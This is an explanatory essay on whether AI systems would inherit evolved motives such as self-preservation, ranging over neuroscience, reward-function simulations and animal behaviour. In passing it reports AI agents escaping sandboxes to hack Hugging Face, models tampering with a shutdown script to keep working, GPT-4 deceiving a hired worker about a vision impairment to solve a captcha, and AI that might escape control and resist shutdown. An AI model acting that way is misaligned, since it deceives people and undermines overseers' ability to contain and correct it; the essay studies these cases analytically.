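# Would artificial minds inherit the motivations that evolution gave animals and humans?

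## The question, and what would count as inheriting a motivation

An evolved motivation is a lasting tendency to seek or avoid something, which an animal has because the tendency helped its ancestors survive or reproduce. Examples in both humans and other animals include hunger, fear, attachment to offspring and rivalry over mates. A computer system has no ancestors in that sense, but people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a sufficiently capable system would want to keep existing or to gain an advantage over others. Much of the disagreement depends on what they think evolution explains.

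Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, argued in September 2019 that it would not. Their article, Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, was a reply to the film plot in which a clever enough computer does whatever it must to survive. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

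1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.
2. In animals, the goals of surviving and reproducing came from natural selection, which wired them into the nervous system as instincts.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.
4. So there is no path by which a wish to survive or dominate could reach an AI system. (This is the weak step.)
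5. So an AI system will serve whatever goals people set for it, and will not try to take over of its own accord.

Zador and LeCun compare animals to argue that intelligence and goals are separate. They write that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for access to females. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals and live mostly alone. This evidence suggests that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

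That seems a fair point about dominance, but it applies much less to survival, since every elephant and orangutan, male or female, looks for food when hungry and escapes danger when it can. The examples are also all evolved animals. They show that selection can produce intelligent creatures with different social motivations, but they don't show what an intelligent system would want if selection had never shaped it.

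The article supports only a weaker claim than the fourth step. It says that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". That is true, but selection is only one way to acquire a motive, and the conclusion requires ruling out the others.

LeCun has described one of the other ways. In the design for autonomous agents that he set out at Meta, a fixed module computes the agent's discomfort, including from damage to the agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* quotes him as placing "basic behavioral drives" in that module. He returned to the idea in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed that companies give their models "maternal instincts" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun answered that hardwired objectives "would be the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans" (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey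 Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*).

This need not be a contradiction. The 2019 article was about accidental takeover, and its argument could be that a machine will have such drives only if somebody deliberately puts them in. This reading makes the argument stronger, but any way the motives could arise without anyone intending them would threaten it.

LeCun still holds the view. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed the leaky sandboxes, the closed computing environments that should have held them. On this account, people gave the agents their goal and then failed to contain them. But a goal does not determine everything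 a system will do to achieve it, and the best-known reply to LeCun is that survival is useful for almost any goal.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari also starts from evolution but reaches the opposite conclusion. He has called survival the most fundamental goal of any agent. Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, doubts that an appeal to evolution explains self-preserving behaviour in machines, or even in living things, according to an account of his essay on the Romanian news site Digi24. His reason concerns what natural selection is.

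### Why a trait evolved, and how it works

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and that some of these heritable differences affect how many offspring they leave. Suppose some rabbits bolt at the first rustle in the grass while others wait to see what made it. If bolting runs in families, and bolters leave more young because foxes eat fewer of them, then after enough generations most rabbits will bolt. Fair Observer's *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* explains that Darwin's theory doesn't require organisms to consciously want to survive, though the results can look purposeful.

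According to Digi24, Marshall describes selection as a historical process that does not give an individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive. The rabbit has a body and a nervous system that respond to foxes. The question "why do rabbits run from foxes?" therefore has two good answers. One, which biologists call the ultimate cause, is the history of which rabbits left descendants. The other, the proximate cause, is what happens in this rabbit now, from the smell of fox to the nerves, hormones and muscles.

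An essay on the website Human Progress defends much the same position as Zador and LeCun, and draws the distinction in terms of goals. An organism doesn't need to want to spread its genes. Evolution gives it nearer goals, such as safety, food, sex and status, that tended to lead to reproduction in the places where its ancestors lived. Staying alive is usually one of these goals, because a dead animal can't breed, but the essay notes well-understood exceptions, such as the honeybee, which dies when it stings. So even animals evolved self-preservation only to the extent that it helped their ancestors leave descendants.

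The two answers can differ completely. If a laboratory assembled a rabbit atom by atom, with every nerve in the usual place, the rabbit would have no ancestors, but it would still run from a fox, because running depends on the nerves and not on how they got there. This is far beyond any laboratory, but it shows that the lack of an evolutionary history does not by itself establish that a mind lacks the motives evolution gave animals.

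### Three ways of preserving oneself

A robot vacuum cleaner goes back to its charger when the battery runs low, and a chatbot might ask its user not to switch it off. Like the rabbit, both do something that keeps them going, but the three behaviors have different kinds of causes.

A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus, such as a rabbit's eyelid closing when something touches its eye. A motive is broader and lasts longer. A rabbit that fears foxes may freeze, run, hide in its burrow or stay away from a good patch of clover, and if one of these fails it can try another. Some motives, called drives, also depend on the animal's internal state. A hungry rabbit is attracted to clover that it would ignore when full.

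The vacuum cleaner is closer to the reflex. Its designers made it return to its dock when its battery is low, and, as Marshall remarks, nobody sees it as a threat to humanity. But it passes the dock when the battery is full, and this dependence on internal state is also what makes hunger a drive. Whether such a simple rule counts as "motivation" is partly a matter of taste. As this case shows, state-dependent behaviour is easy to build, so we can infer very little about its origin when we find it in a machine.

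An instrumental goal is something that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Someone running for a train to get to a meeting will stop if they hear that the meeting is cancelled. A rabbit's fear of foxes doesn't depend on another goal in this way, and it persists after the rabbit has finished eating. If a chatbot resists a shutdown because it has an unfinished task, then staying on is an instrumental goal for it. Marshall is inclined to interpret recent tests this way, after some models interfered with a shutdown script and kept working on their problems.

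He adds that what continues is different in each case. Even with no fox nearby, a rabbit works to stay alive by breathing, repairing tissue, fighting infection, and rebuilding its gut lining every few days from food that the lining absorbed. An AI system does no comparable work on itself, because equipment that people have set up keeps it running.

### Where a chatbot's words come from

The chatbot's request has further possible sources, and to see them one needs to know roughly how engineers make a chatbot.

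A language model is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) that engineers train to predict text. It cannot predict exactly which word will follow a passage, so it gives a probability to each possible word (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). It produces sentences by repeatedly choosing a likely word, adding it to the passage and predicting again.

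In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to high rewards become more likely. In a game such as chess, this feedback may come only at the end, so the system has to work backwards to estimate how much credit each move deserves.

Post-training is the stage after text prediction that shapes the model's character and behavior. Experts may write good answers for the model to learn from. People may also rate the model's own answers, and training then shifts the model towards the kind they rated highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For computer programs and mathematical proofs, an automatic check can replace the human rater.

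Text prediction alone can produce speech that sounds motivated. heise online's *AI models do not want to be switched off* describes how a user named Marcus listed the harmless ingredients of a drink for ChatGPT and asked what would happen if he drank it. ChatGPT replied that he would be dead. He had phrased the question like a line from a crime novel, where the drink is usually poisoned.

In a more famous case, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, told a hired worker that it needed help with a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out, because it had a vision impairment. According to Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, researchers had instructed the model to hire someone and had given it an account and a false name. The excuse was statistically likely, because many people who cannot see captchas well complain about them online.

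Human writing is also full of people who do not want to die, so a chatbot could ask its user to leave it running because that is how such stories tend to go. It could also ask because the shutdown would interrupt a task, or because raters in post-training happened to prefer answers with warmth and personality. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and heise online itself cautions that the story-continuation account is too simple as it stands.

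### Carry-over

A motivation in an artificial agent is a carry-over if its causes go back, through copying, design or learning, to natural selection on biological ancestors. A motivation that only resembles an animal's or a human's does not count. Motivation here means what a system tends to seek or avoid, whether or not it experiences anything.

A motivation counts as a carry-over only if the motivation itself is passed on to the machine. A causal history that includes human evolution is not enough, because in a loose sense everything people make has one. Engineers build vacuum cleaners because people like clean floors, and that liking may well have evolutionary origins, but it is the owner's motive and the machine did not receive it.

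A useful check for whether a machine inherited a motivation is to ask whether it would want something else if its makers' ancestors had wanted other things. Zador and LeCun imagine a similar change in ancestry when they suggest that humans descended from orangutans or elephants might be less inclined to see a link between intelligence and dominance. The vacuum cleaner's motivation would stay the same, since its batteries would run down whoever its makers' ancestors were. A chatbot that pleads because human authors dread death would change, because creatures without that dread would have written different books. The laboratory rabbit's fear is inherited if its makers copied a living rabbit, whose fear came from a long history of being hunted by foxes. If its atoms had fallen together by chance, the rabbit would run just as fast, but its fear would not be inherited.

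The rival explanations predict different behaviour. If a chatbot pleads not to be shut down because it has an unfinished task, it should stop pleading when the task is finished. If it learned to plead from stories, its pleading should depend on how story-like the scene is, whether or not a task is pending. The difference matters for anyone who wants to remove the behaviour, since changing the task will do little about a habit learned from text. It matters less for the immediate danger because, as Marshall grants, resistance to shutdown can be dangerous even where it shows no desire to survive.

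There are five paths by which a machine might come to have an evolved motivation, or something that looks like one:

- Scientists could copy an animal's or a person's nervous system into a computer, with the circuits for fear and hunger included.
- Engineers could design drives on the animal model, as LeCun and Hinton both propose.
- A language model could learn human motives from text, because people who had those motives wrote it.
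- A system with some quite different goal could protect itself as a means to that goal.
- AI systems could undergo a new process of selection of their own, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks believes is already under way.

An AI can inherit evolved motivations through copying, design or learning from text. Self-protection that arises as a means to another goal is not inherited, because it would take the same form whatever the ancestors of the AI's makers had been like.

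If machines underwent selection themselves, they would have a lineage, though not a living one, and any will to survive that resulted would be newly evolved, not inherited from animals or humans. Such selection would also bear on a different part of Zador and LeCun's argument, the premise that AI systems have not gone through natural selection. That premise described the systems of 2019 and may not hold for later ones. According to Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, evolution would apply to machines just as it does to living things once they could act on their own and improve their own designs. Even the Human Progress essay makes an exception for AI systems that escaped human control and replicated through many rounds of selection, and it expects these systems to resist being switched off.

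## How natural selection builds a motivation into an animal

A young rabbit inherits its parents' fear of foxes indirectly, through their genes. Genes are stretches of DNA that cells use to make proteins, and those proteins affect how the rabbit's brain grows. Which rabbits survive depends on what they do when a fox appears, but they pass on only DNA to the next generation. Every evolved motivation therefore has to develop from genetic instructions for building a nervous system, and DNA has far less room for those instructions than the finished brain would seem to need.

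### How much the genome can specify

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) compared how much information the human genome can hold with the amount of wiring in the brain. DNA is a chain of units called base pairs. Each base pair has four possible values, so it carries two bits (two yes-or-no answers). The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it can hold roughly 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte.

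The human brain has about 100 billion neurons. Each makes a thousand or more connections, called synapses, for a total of some 100 trillion. A complete wiring list would have to give the destination of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the list would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is around 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome described nothing except the brain. At just one bit per synapse, the list would still be some 16,000 times too long.

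The same calculation gives a much shorter list for a very small nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, which take under 60,000 bits to list. Its genes could specify every connection, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A mammal's genes can only supply rules for growing the connections.

A mammal doesn't have to learn most of what is in its brain, because a short rule can produce a very large and orderly structure. For example, if every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, the result is a grid, which can be any size. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. His best example is probably the burrowing of deer mice, because it separates the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows of different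 length and complexity, and pups fostered by another species grow up to dig like their biological parents.

Learning also takes time, which can put an animal at a disadvantage. Zador imagines two species that do equally well as adults, one of which performs at 98% of its adult level from birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second, since more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is useful where the world varies too much for a fixed response. A fruit-eating animal might evolve a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the fruit grows. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a follow-up from 2024, models evolution and learning as nested loops, with evolution adjusting the genome across generations and learning adjusting neural circuits within a lifetime.

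Natural selection can give an animal a motivation without also giving it the knowledge needed to satisfy it. For example, genes that make ripe fruit taste good don't need to contain a map of the forest, because an animal that likes the taste will learn where the fruit grows.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes where in the brain such likings are located. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) divides the brain by whether a region "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are of no use to the animal early in life and become useful through experience. More than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, learns this way and belongs to what he calls the learning subsystem. The rest, mainly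 the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, whose circuits are built by the genes to do particular jobs.

One of these jobs is to hold the innate reward function, the genetically built circuits that score events as good or bad for the animal and so steer its learning. Hunger is a drive because, when an animal is short of food, the steering subsystem produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Different reward functions also explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining status, although Byrnes says this is oversimplified.

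The steering subsystem can also trigger behavior without any learning. When a dark shape expands in the upper part of a mouse's visual field, it is often a diving bird, and a circuit in the brainstem detects it and sets off an escape. A mouse that had to learn this response from experience might be killed before it did.

In Byrnes's account, both subsystems are ancient, and compassion and curiosity depend on the steering subsystem just as much as hunger does. The best-known earlier account of this kind is the "triune brain" theory, in which evolution added a mammalian brain and then a rational one on top of an old reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that theory because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers.

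The main anatomical evidence comes from counting cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort cells by which genes are active in them. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had expected it to be in the cortex, which one estimate put at as many as 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum have many more neurons but largely repeat the same types. This is roughly what one would expect if Byrnes is right, because a general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of one module, whereas thirst, swallowing and nausea each need their own circuit.

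Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence that such circuits can motivate. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which researchers produced thirst, itch or nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. In human patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair and shame.

This isn't independent confirmation of the theory. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing. The cell counts come from published atlases and don't depend on him, but a brainstem full of specialised circuits is compatible with either a cortex that starts out random or one in which genes have already arranged a good deal.

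That second possibility is the main point in dispute. Byrnes defends it in the preceding part of his series, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, with evidence including data from newborns and the similarity of different areas of cortex, but says he isn't sure whether his view is mainstream. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that brain-imaging studies find genetic influences on structure and function in every region, including the cortex. Byrnes accepts that the large-scale layout of the cortex is innate and claims only that the fine local connections start out random. He compares the cortex to an artificial image-recognition network, whose designers fix the order of the layers and leave the individual connection strengths to training.

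So the imaging results don't refute him, and the two sides disagree about how fine-grained the genetic influence is. Innate motivations also don't have to be present at birth. Both sides expect some, such as sexual desire, to appear or grow stronger as the body matures.

### Can genes make an animal afraid of death?

If most of the brain does learn from scratch, genes can't easily connect motivations to anything the animal has learned. They can attach a mouse's escape circuit to a detector in the brainstem because the detector grows in a predictable place. But nothing determines in advance which cells in the visual cortex will come to respond to hawks, so genes can't attach the circuit to those cells.

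Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, concluded from this in 2022 that the genome can't specify a circuit that becomes active when someone thinks about death and then makes them afraid. People learn the concept of death during childhood, from stories, funerals and dead pets, and it presumably involves different neurons in different people. The same would go for thoughts about one's family, being cheated, or someone else's higher status. Turner contrasts these with direct sensory signals. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could build a simple detector for cute faces there and connect it to reward.

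Turner cites people blind from birth as evidence against the idea that concepts end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, where the genes could wire a circuit to them. These people's brains divide up the work very differently, so a circuit wired to the location where sighted people typically hold the concept of a person would probably miss it. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. Turner put the chance that the genome has direct access to several such concepts at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

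If he is right, the phrase "survival instinct" is misleading even for humans. Selection would have given people separate aversions to pain, suffocation, heights and sudden loud noises, each of which tended to keep their ancestors alive. The fear of death itself would come later, when a person who already cares about many things learns that death would end all of them. Byrnes, too, doubts that humans have a hardwired fear of death. On this view, human self-preservation is partly an instrumental goal, one that an artificial mind could also form.

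Miller thinks an argument like Turner's would also rule out the evolution of the spine. The genome never had to locate a finished spine to build one. Selection among slightly different spines was enough, and Miller sees no reason why fear or jealousy should be different. He also points to heritability, the share of the variation in a trait among people in a population that is associated with their genetic differences. Behavioural traits are substantially heritable, and their heritability tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. He argues that it should fall if genes set up only a few crude rewards before birth and upbringing did the rest.

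The point about spines doesn't seem to address Turner's claim, which is about one structure finding another that doesn't exist until the animal has learned something. A spine never has to find such a structure, so it shows only that genes can build complicated structures, which Turner doesn't deny.

Heritability is a better objection, but it can't settle the matter either, because it doesn't identify a mechanism. Byrnes takes twin studies seriously, and he expects heritability to rise with age on his own theory. Suppose a woman has an innate reward function that would make authoritarian politics appealing to her, but she grows up without hearing a case for them. She won't hold such views as a child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more books, and eventually she finds the arguments that appeal to her. Her genes then affect her opinions more than they did in childhood, even though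 none of those genes refers to politics.

A more direct reply to Turner is that genes could pick out a concept by examples. One critic imagines a genome that stores a few compressed images of trees. Once the brain has developed, a circuit could find the neuron that responds most strongly to all of them and connect it to a reward. Genes could pick out death similarly, as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. These examples would only need to fit death better than they fit any other concept the person has, not define it exactly.

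Turner grants that this is possible but thinks it unlikely to explain much of human psychology. Another participant in the debate added that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, which would be odd if the fear appeared automatically once children learned the concept. That seems to be a real problem for this explanation of the fear of death. It is a weaker objection for sexual attraction or the fear of heights, because people can sense the relevant cues more directly.

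Byrnes's own solution is a learned version of the same idea. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes his proposal that the learning subsystem contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and predicts one signal from the steering subsystem, for example that the animal is about to flinch. When the prediction is right, the connections that contributed to it stay and the others grow weaker. After a cat has scratched a child a few times, the child's concept of that cat will predict flinching, even though the steering subsystem contains nothing about cats. Merely thinking about stroking the cat may then be enough to cause unease.

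Some evidence from other animals supports this. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to separate compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song the bird has memorised from an older bird, so a learned pattern can help determine what counts as a reward. But Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, and Asterisk acknowledges that nobody has yet fully worked out the biology or the algorithm.

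### How chicks learn whom to follow and monkeys learn what to fear

Imprinting is the standard example of a simple innate mechanism that directs a motivation at a learned object. A chick needs to stay close to its mother, but its genes can't specify what she looks like. Instead, it hatches with a tendency to approach things that move nearby, and it learns the features of whatever it follows, which is normally the hen. Eckhard Hess, who studied mallards in the 1950s, found that ducklings imprinted most strongly between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Once imprinted, they follow that object, even if it is a person.

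In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues separated the innate and learned parts of a chick's attraction to its mother. They kept chicks in the dark after hatching and then showed them either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. Chicks that had seen the box came to prefer it. When the researchers damaged a small region of the forebrain, chicks lost their preference for a familiar box but still developed a general preference for the fowl. Chicks therefore seem to have one system that directs them towards roughly hen-like things and another that learns what their own mother looks like.

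Fear of snakes in monkeys depends on learning too. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory usually show little fear of snakes, while those from the wild are often terrified of them. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka wanted to know whether a laboratory monkey could learn the fear by watching another monkey, and whether it would learn to fear other things as easily.

For a study published in 1989, researchers filmed monkeys behaving fearfully and spliced the film so that the same reaction seemed to have different causes. Over 12 sessions, separate groups of other monkeys watched a monkey that seemed to be afraid of toy snakes, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. The observers came to fear the snakes and the crocodile, but not the flowers or the rabbit, although the frightened behaviour on the screen was just as intense.

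In Cook and Mineka's next study, in 1990, each observer saw both objects. Some watched a monkey react with fear to toy snakes and calmly to artificial flowers, and learned to fear only snakes. Others saw the reverse and learned to fear neither. The researchers also tested whether the flowers were just harder to make out or remember on video, by using the same images as signals in a task where monkeys worked for food. The monkeys learned about as fast with the flowers as with the snakes, so a general difficulty in telling the flowers apart can't account for the result.

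These monkeys, then, inherited a readiness to learn one fear more easily than another. The experiments don't show how this readiness works. There might be a special link between snake-like shapes and fear, or the monkeys' visual system might draw more attention to such shapes when something alarming is happening, which would make the association easier to form. Either way, the genes need only supply a rough visual cue, and the monkey learns from other monkeys' behaviour that the animal is dangerous.

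### Why the best reward is not fitness itself

Following a moving shape is another of the more immediate goals that animals evolved instead of a wish to spread their genes. Why didn't they simply evolve that wish?

Part of the answer is timing. An animal that received its only reward for successful reproduction would get no guidance until it was nearly too late to use it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the question precise. They define the optimal reward function by the success of the animal that learns from it:

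r* = the reward function r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here h is the complete history of a learning agent's life in an environment drawn at random from those it might be born into, and F is the fitness score for that history. The agent never observes F, but learns to get as much reward as it can from the reward function r, which assigns rewards from moment to moment. One reward function is better than another if agents that learn from it have higher fitness on average.

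They tested this on a simulated agent living in a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner of the grid has food and another has water. These corners change between lives but stay fixed within a life. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one time step, and the agent gains a point of fitness for every step when it isn't hungry. Drinking earns no fitness. But a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

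Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Each consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for every combination of hunger and thirst, and each life lasted 75,000 steps. This was the winner:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained per step | Reward in the best function |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
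| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. Both states have the same fitness value, but the best reward function gives a slightly lower reward when the agent is thirsty, so the agent acts as if it wants water for its own sake. Every reward function that did better than the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst in this way.

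The penalty for thirst helps the agent learn to drink sooner. If only eating brings a reward, drinking has no immediate benefit, and the agent needs many trips across the grid to discover that it can eat only after it has drunk. With the penalty, drinking increases the agent's reward at once. In principle, the learning method that Singh and colleagues used would find the best behaviour for any of these reward functions given unlimited time, so even an agent rewarded only for eating would learn to drink. The separate liking for water is useful to an agent that learns slowly and has only one lifetime in which to learn.

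The size of the penalty matters too. Fitness was highest when the difference between the two hungry states was 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of values did better than having no penalty. With a much larger penalty, the agent kept itself well watered but didn't eat often enough.

A second simulation produced something like curiosity. The agent now had to open one of two boxes and eat the food at once, before it escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain any fitness in the first half. The best of some 54,000 reward functions still made opening a box mildly rewarding. Agents with this reward spent the first half opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

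These worlds are very simple, and the researchers found the best reward functions by testing every one on their list, without reproduction or mutation. The results therefore show which reward functions selection would favour if it could find them, but not how close real animals come to the best one. Later work let simulated populations evolve their rewards.

They do suggest how genes and learning divide the work. Thirst prevents eating in every life, so that fact can be built into the reward function. The location of the water changes from life to life, so the agent has to learn it. This division works only as long as the world stays as it was when the reward function was chosen. If thirst stopped interfering with eating, the agent would still find thirst unpleasant and keep walking back and forth to the water.

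## What evolved motivations do outside the conditions that shaped them

Many animals behave like the simulated agent that keeps fetching water it no longer needs. Their surroundings can change within a few generations, while their genes still produce the motivations that suited the old surroundings.

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". A fitness-maximizer would work out how to leave the most descendants in each new situation and act on that, whereas an adaptation-executer does whatever its inherited nervous system inclines it to do, even where this no longer helps it reproduce. Animals execute adaptations because selection only changes which genes are common in later generations, so it can't adjust an individual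 animal's behaviour when that animal meets an unfamiliar problem.

To tell whether animals maximise their expected fitness or only execute evolved behaviours, we have to observe them in conditions that differ from those they evolved in. Some readers find this distinction confused, because Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only executed instructions, and executing them was how it maximised its chances of winning. Perhaps animals maximise their expected fitness in the same way. While conditions stay the same, both descriptions fit the same behaviour. But if the rules of chess changed overnight so that the player who gets checkmated wins, a person who wanted to win would start exposing their own king, while Deep Blue would keep attacking its opponent's.

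### Sugar and sweeteners

For a primate foraging in a forest, sweetness was a good sign of ripe fruit, which provided energy. Food was often scarce, so there was little danger in liking sweetness too much. Newborn babies already prefer sweet water to plain, so the preference doesn't depend on learning what sugar does.

A sweetshop offers sweetness without the scarcity or searching that came with it when human tastes evolved. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds served fitness directly, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which doesn't happen. Animals do make a few such adjustments. For example, a rat short of sodium develops a strong taste for salt. But the ancestors of rats repeatedly ran short of sodium, so selection could build a response to it. Selection had little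 opportunity to do the same for excess sugar, because human ancestors rarely had the chance to eat too much of it.

The artificial sweetener sucralose activates the same receptor on the tongue as table sugar and tastes about 600 times as sweet, but provides almost no calories. Someone who picks a diet cola satisfies a liking for sweetness while deliberately avoiding the calories that the liking evolved to help people obtain.

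The gut, like the tongue, detects sugar. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues gave mice a choice between sugar water and water with an artificial sweetener. The mice drank about equally from both at first, but within two days they were drinking almost only the sugar water, because cells in the gut respond to glucose and signal its arrival to the brain. This second evolved check makes the motivation harder to satisfy with a substitute, but the motivation is still a response to cues, and the gut's signal rewards sugar even in an overfed mouse.

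### Tinbergen's exaggerated stimuli

The zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that an artificial cue can trigger a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot near the tip of their parent's yellow bill, and the parent then regurgitates food. Tinbergen and his students held models in front of young chicks and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands, which looks nothing like a gull to a human, drew roughly a quarter more pecks than a lifelike plaster head.

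He also offered oystercatchers a choice of eggs. The birds tried to sit on an egg far too large for them rather than one of their own.

The usual explanation is that selection can correct a preference only within the range of things that animals meet. No oystercatcher lays a giant egg, so a bird that prefers larger eggs will do well in every natural nest, and its ancestors lost nothing by having a preference with no upper limit. The same reasoning applies to a liking for sweetness that formed before anyone refined sugar.

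In his early tests of spot colour with gull chicks, Tinbergen showed the model with the red spot more often than the others, so the chicks may have got used to it. He later adjusted his figures to allow for this. When Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the tests in 2009, showing each model equally often, the chicks did prefer red.

### Contraception

In the examples so far, a motivation was separated from food or parental care, which are themselves only means to reproduction. Contraception separates the desire for sex from reproduction itself. Before contraception existed, people who wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies left descendants whether or not they wanted to. A couple using a condom usually know that sex can lead to pregnancy, and they use that knowledge to prevent it. Their intelligence helps them satisfy the desires they have, which need not include leaving more descendants.

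A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would try to donate to every sperm bank that would take him, but very few men do. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, about a third of the rate that would keep the population steady.

Contraception doesn't explain all of the fall in birth rates, since housing, work and late marriage matter too. Many people still want children badly, and this wish is another evolved motivation that leads to reproduction when people act on it. The gap between what people want and what selection favors is real, but we are seeing it early, since the contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960. If the wish for children is partly heritable, people who have it strongly will leave more descendants, and it may become more common.

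### Ground squirrels that still recognise snakes

The taste for sugar can also disappear. Members of the cat family live on meat and can't taste sweetness, because one of their genes for the sweet receptor no longer works. Biologists call the weakening or removal of a source of selection "relaxed selection", and motivations vary greatly in how long they survive it.

The psychologist Richard Coss studied this in California ground squirrels, whose pups are common prey for rattlesnakes and gopher snakes. Adult squirrels confront a snake by stretching towards it, staring, waving their tails and kicking sand in its face, which may drive it off to hunt elsewhere. But these snakes are absent around Lake Tahoe. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009), a review that Coss co-wrote, puts the period without them at about 70,000 years. An earlier estimate for Lake Tahoe and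 Mount Shasta was 300,000 years.

Coss and Biardi (1997), in *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels*, compared wild-caught adults from ten sites, five where rattlesnakes and gopher snakes were abundant and five where they were rare or absent. Each squirrel met a caged rattlesnake and a caged gopher snake, five days apart. All the squirrels treated both snakes as potentially dangerous, regardless of their own experience or their population's history.

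The squirrels differed only in their arousal, which can be measured by how much a frightened squirrel's tail fur stands on end. Those from sites with many snakes were calmer. Coss and Biardi suggest that selection had reduced their anxiety because calmer squirrels make better decisions at close range. If so, the squirrels from sites without snakes still feared them but had lost the calm that made this fear useful.

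Learning can't easily explain how the squirrels recognize snakes. Laboratory-born pups descended from squirrels at a snake-rich site recognized snakes at 40 or 41 days old, the first day they showed any sign of seeing patterns. But one critic objected that a snake might just be generally alarming to a squirrel, and that the laboratory could exaggerate the effect.

Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings (1990), in *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System*, filmed squirrels for ten minutes with a gopher snake and, separately, with a domestic rat as a control. California squirrels that had never met a snake harassed the snake more than twice as much as they harassed the rat, and above ground they waved their tails only at the snake, so their response was specific to the snake rather than general alarm. However, these squirrels came from a place with many snakes, so the result doesn't by itself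 show that the Lake Tahoe population has kept an equally specific response.

The other squirrels in that study were laboratory-born Arctic ground squirrels, whose ancestors had lived without snakes for about 3 million years. They didn't distinguish the snake from the rat, and they went closer to the snake, which struck them more often. They could still throw sand, but the behavior had lost its connection to snakes. Coss and Biardi report that several Arctic squirrels threw sand vigorously at a caged cat, which looks somewhat like the lynx that hunts them in the wild.

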